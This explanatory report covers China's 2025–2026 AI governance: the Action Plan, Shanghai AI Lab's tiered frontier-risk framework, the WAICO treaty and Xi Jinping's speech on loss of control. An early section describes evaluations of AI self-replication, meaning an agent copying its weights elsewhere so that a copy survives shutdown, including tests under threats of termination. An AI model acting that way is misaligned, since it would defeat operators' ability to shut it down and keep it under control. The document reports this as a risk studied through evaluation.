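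### Tiers in practice: the case of self-replication

Point 10 leaves open how many risk tiers there should be, what would put an AI system into one of them, and what should happen then. The lab's framework answers these questions for frontier models and covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

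*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from Shanghai AI Lab, explains the method and applies the framework to 18 models. Evaluators set each yellow line, the early warning before a red line, by describing a specific way the unacceptable outcome could happen. They consider where the model is running, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities the threat requires. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer may release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control the release. In the red zone, development or deployment stops until the risk is under control.

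In their paper on the 45-degree law, Yang and colleagues had proposed yellow lines to complement the policies of companies such as Anthropic, which add protections as their models become more capable. They also said that scientists would first have to agree on what the risks are and where the boundaries should lie.

Self-replication is an example of what this adds to the Action Plan. The technical report defines it as an AI agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, software and everything else it needs to run. The danger is that the copy could keep running after the operators had shut down the original. This threat comes from the model itself rather than from a criminal using it. It also depends on what the model can access, because a chatbot with no access to its own weights or to other computers can't copy itself,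 however capable it is.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab placed most of the models in the green zone for self-replication. It placed several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in the yellow zone. No model crossed a red line in any area. An updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added a test of whether models copy themselves under repeated threats of termination.

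The Action Plan doesn't mention self-replication. A government could follow point 10 by sorting AI systems according to their number of users or the content they produce, without ever testing whether they can replicate themselves. A developer that followed the framework would have to run that test and restrict a model that did too well on it. But the framework is a guideline, and no law obliges a company to use it.

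The yellow zone's "controlled deployment" also means little for a model that anyone can already download. Thirteen of the 18 models had openly available weights, and most of the 18 were in the yellow zone for persuasion, so some of the open models must have been there. The open-source guidelines in point 5 would have to deal with this problem.

The results are now old, since the lab tested models available by 10 July 2025. Even then, it could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI later began tracking models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, as it explained in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

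### What had come of the plan by December 2026

The clearest progress has been at the UN. Point 11 supported the creation and "early operation" of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly has since set up the panel, whose 40 experts from different regions and disciplines provide independent scientific assessments. The UN launched the dialogue in September 2025, and its first full meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, discussed the panel's preliminary findings, as Yao Xu and colleagues report. China can claim to have supported both bodies but not to have invented them, because UN members had already committed to them in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, which point 11 cites.

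In their progress report, Yao Xu and colleagues credit the Action Plan with moving global governance from principles towards projects, though many of their examples are further agreements, including statements by the BRICS countries and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and an action plan with African states. The report is not an independent assessment, because they work at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which officials launched at the same opening ceremony as the plan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

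Ministers from China and Southeast Asia have agreed to promote the launch of a China–ASEAN AI Safety Network, the example closest to point 10. It would cover safety assessments, early warning of model risks, deepfake detection and emergency coordination. If it starts work, it could show whether countries with different rules can accept each other's tests.

Several Chinese documents match parts of the plan. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In the Carnegie Endowment's view (2025), it also contained the first authoritative discussion of the dangers of open-weight models. But the framework series began in 2024, before the Action Plan, so the plan can't be its origin. Later in 2025 a standards body issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, though Concordia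 AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly. A third version of the governance framework followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI also reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks.

Think tanks and forums have been active too, as point 13 encouraged. At the November 2025 World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, about 40 experts proposed a global framework for managing frontier risks with the UN at its centre. Zeng Yi, who had argued for a UN office on AI at the 2024 safety forum, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Governments have no obligation to adopt the proposal.

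Attention to safety has declined in international diplomacy. Yao Xu and colleagues observe that the summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026 focused on development and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. They recommend that China put development at the centre of AI governance while still cooperating on safety.

China's commitment to the UN as the main channel has also become harder to judge. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, likewise found that the UN's work on AI was advancing but concluded that China also wanted to build alternative institutions.

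## 2025 to 2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization and Xi Jinping's speech on AI risk

WAICO is the most ambitious of these alternatives. Li Qiang proposed it in his opening speech on 26 July 2025. The Action Plan did not specify who would carry it out. WAICO could eventually do part of that work, mainly on development. A year later Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, a subject missing from both the Declaration and the Action Plan. The treaty his foreign minister had signed the day before deals with AI's risks only in general terms.

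### From proposal to treaty

Xi promoted the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders on 1 November 2025, at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. On 17 June 2026, at a press conference on a white paper about global governance, officials in Beijing announced that they were stepping up preparations for the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the project as China's response to the developing countries of the "Global South", which wanted help closing the digital divide.

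Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nearly a year after Li's speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

The ministry calls WAICO an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, so it is not a UN agency. In the 2023 Initiative, China wanted talks on an international AI body to take place within the UN framework. WAICO partly departs from that position, although one of its tasks is to support the UN.

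### What the agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, explains the agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to address AI's risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian uses, whereas the 2023 Initiative had at least urged prudence on military AI.

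WAICO's functions include capacity building, scientific cooperation, support for open-source development, and work with the UN and other international bodies. It is also supposed to run a platform that matches supply with demand among its members, and to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Li Qiang asked for the same kind of coordination at the 2024 conference, when no institution existed to attempt it.

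A Council of the member states makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council must first try for consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 members, fewer than half of the total, could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China, so in principle the others could outvote it. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying much of the technology.

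Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that borrows from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. These conditions would still allow an AI company to help fund the body that coordinates rules for its products.

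Membership is open to any state that the Council approves, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

### Two approvals out of three

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. This allows an early start, but Magliveras warns that if only three countries ratified, two of them would make a quorum, and WAICO could become a bilateral arrangement. Its future would then depend on how quickly the other signatories ratified.

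China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). By 18 November the Russian government had accepted it and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so there are two known approvals, one short of the three required.

WAICO is therefore still more of a plan than a working organisation. On 9 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify and that this showed its commitment to the preparations, the Shanghai business outlet Yicai reported. Guo said China would now push for WAICO to start operating and would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it after the summer's signings, and no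 appointments have become public since.

### What WAICO could do about safety

Managing risk is the last of the agreement's four purposes and is not among the three priorities SESEC lists for WAICO. The first is capacity building through policy exchanges, training and joint research. The second is matching supply with demand, which is meant to spread the use of AI through members' economies. For instance, a government that needed software to detect crop disease might use the platform to find a supplier. The third is supporting the UN, especially its Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact.

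None of the functions that Magliveras describes would let WAICO inspect a model, make a developer test it or stop its release. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, is not a member. If WAICO improves safety, it will probably do so indirectly. For example, if its members agreed on a common test for dangerous capabilities, companies that wanted to sell in those countries would have a reason to run it, and WAICO could manage the mutual recognition of assessments that the Action Plan proposed. But members could just as easily agree on tests for content or data protection.

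Magliveras thinks WAICO might go further and issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. In his view, it could then shape the UN's discussions, since the UN's own AI initiatives cannot produce binding law. This is possible, but he doesn't identify a provision that would make the Council's decisions override national law. WAICO's commitment to national sovereignty, which SESEC emphasises, also makes voluntary standards more likely than binding rules.

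### Who joined and who stayed out

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to 37. SESEC groups the signatories by region and places Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
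| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November Guo put the number of founding members at 38, though Yicai's report doesn't name the newest one. "Member" is a loose term, because a country that has signed the agreement isn't bound by it until it ratifies.

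The list of 37 includes no country from the G7 or the European Union. India is also missing, which counts against the suggestion, reported by Magliveras, that WAICO is an offshoot of the BRICS group, although several other BRICS countries have signed. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening ceremony. The Shanghai Municipal Government counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference, so many governments attended without signing.

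A Chinese centre for scientific exchange estimates that the 37 countries make up nearly half of the world's territory and population. China accounts for a large share of both, and SESEC points out that most of the others have limited technological abilities.

### A seat for countries left out, or a route to Chinese standards

Supporters see WAICO as a way for developing countries to share in the benefits of AI and the decisions about it. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected its growing commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry also praised the goal of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. CGTN reported that many foreign guests at the conference welcomed the new organisation. Guterres's presence at the signing also gave it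 some standing, though it didn't commit the UN to anything.

Developing countries have reason to feel excluded. Tabassi and colleagues describe how, that same summer, the G7 included executives of frontier AI companies in the leaders' talks at Évian in France. Few of WAICO's signatories have such companies, and none belongs to the G7. But the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July was open to all 193 member states, so WAICO isn't the only forum where these countries can take part. Its advantage would be training, technology and joint projects, which the UN's yearly discussion among governments doesn't provide.

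Critics worry about who will supply the technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led groups such as the Global Partnership on AI and a way to push developing countries towards China's "AI stack" of models, software and hardware. A country that built its public services on Chinese systems might find it hard to change supplier. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

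The supporters and the critics may both be right. A government can want cheap AI and a voice in writing the rules, and accept some dependence on China in return. Schaefer thinks this offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to build technology organisations, which have had little success. But he wants to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding that WAICO is gaining support. Of the eight that joined in late July, only Georgia is in Europe, and none is a major AI power. Once the Council starts work, better evidence will come from whose technical standards it adopts and whether suppliers outside China can use the matching platform.

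### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi opened the conference with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He told the audience that WAICO "has come into being in Shanghai", although the agreement still needed its three ratifications. He also made several offers to developing countries for the next five years: 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and access for 30 countries to an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. He announced these as China's own commitments, so they don't depend on WAICO becoming operational.

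Xi made four recommendations, on open innovation, security and control, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. In the second, he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. Inherent risks arise in the technology itself, for example from a flaw in a model's design, while secondary risks come from its use and its effects on society. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control".

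Near the end he returned to the subject and said countries should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He didn't explain how control might fail, set any red lines or propose duties for developers of frontier models.

Xi's 2023 Initiative had already demanded permanent human control, and the Action Plan had already called for emergency response. The speech is still notable because Xi restored the demand for human control, which both the Declaration and the Action Plan had left out, and named loss of control as a danger in its own right. Speakers at the safety forum had discussed that danger in 2024, but this doesn't show that Xi got the idea from them.

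In the same passage Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but China has repeatedly objected to American restrictions on selling it advanced chips. His recommendation on security was therefore partly about trade, and could support fewer export controls as well as closer oversight of AI systems.

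### How much "loss of control" means

Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, knows of no earlier occasion when Xi mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He gave a similar warning at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Outsiders usually see only summaries of those sessions, whereas he gave this speech to a public audience and its full text is available.

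Arcesati doubts, however, that China's leaders are worried about alignment as safety researchers use the word, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what its makers intended. The phrase "inherent risks" may indicate concern about models that behave unpredictably. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal pointed towards a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. A government could pursue that aim by limiting how much officials or students rely on chatbots, without researching whether a model would resist being shut down.

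Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group puts more weight on where in his speech Xi raised safety. Chinese leaders used to leave the subject to the end of their speeches or mention it briefly alongside other topics, Lu writes. Xi gave it a prominent place, and had also discussed it at some length a few days earlier at a national science conference. A comparison with 2024 supports Lu's view. Safety appeared only in the last of Li Qiang's three proposals that year, but it was the second of Xi's four in 2026. The WAICO agreement, however, puts risk last.

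Lu attributes the shift to Chinese models coming close to the frontier. While they were behind, officials could treat the safety of foundation models (the general-purpose systems on which developers build applications) as a distant problem and regulate the applications instead. Now China also has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers and governments. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models.

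The speech may lead to stricter rules within China. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. Xi also encouraged open source in the speech, which is hard to combine with tighter limits because developers can't recall open models. Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict access to some of its open models, but it isn't clear whether officials are worried about dangerous behaviour or about foreigners obtaining Chinese know-how. The AI regulator's warning in September suggests that concern about loss of control extended beyond Xi's speech.

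### The initiatives on agents and development

Around the time of the conference, China's internet regulator published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents, and the state planning commission published an AI Development Cooperation Action Plan. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that the initiative has a section on respecting different models of governance and that the plan includes a promise to contribute scientific "public goods" to the Global South. Costigan thinks such promises appeal to the many countries without frontier AI companies, but doubts that China would put them ahead of its own political preferences. Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese systems. Beijing is unlikely to support that project, even though China calls for cultural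 diversity in AI.

Agents were also a major subject in the smaller forums. Samm Sacks heard participants ask whether agents should have legal status and liability, whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from the factory until they are scrapped, and how agents from different countries could work together. They also discussed how an agent that needs a lot of personal data can comply with laws that require consent and limit data collection. Concordia AI's forum had "Agentic" in its title that year, but no public record of its speakers' remarks has been found.
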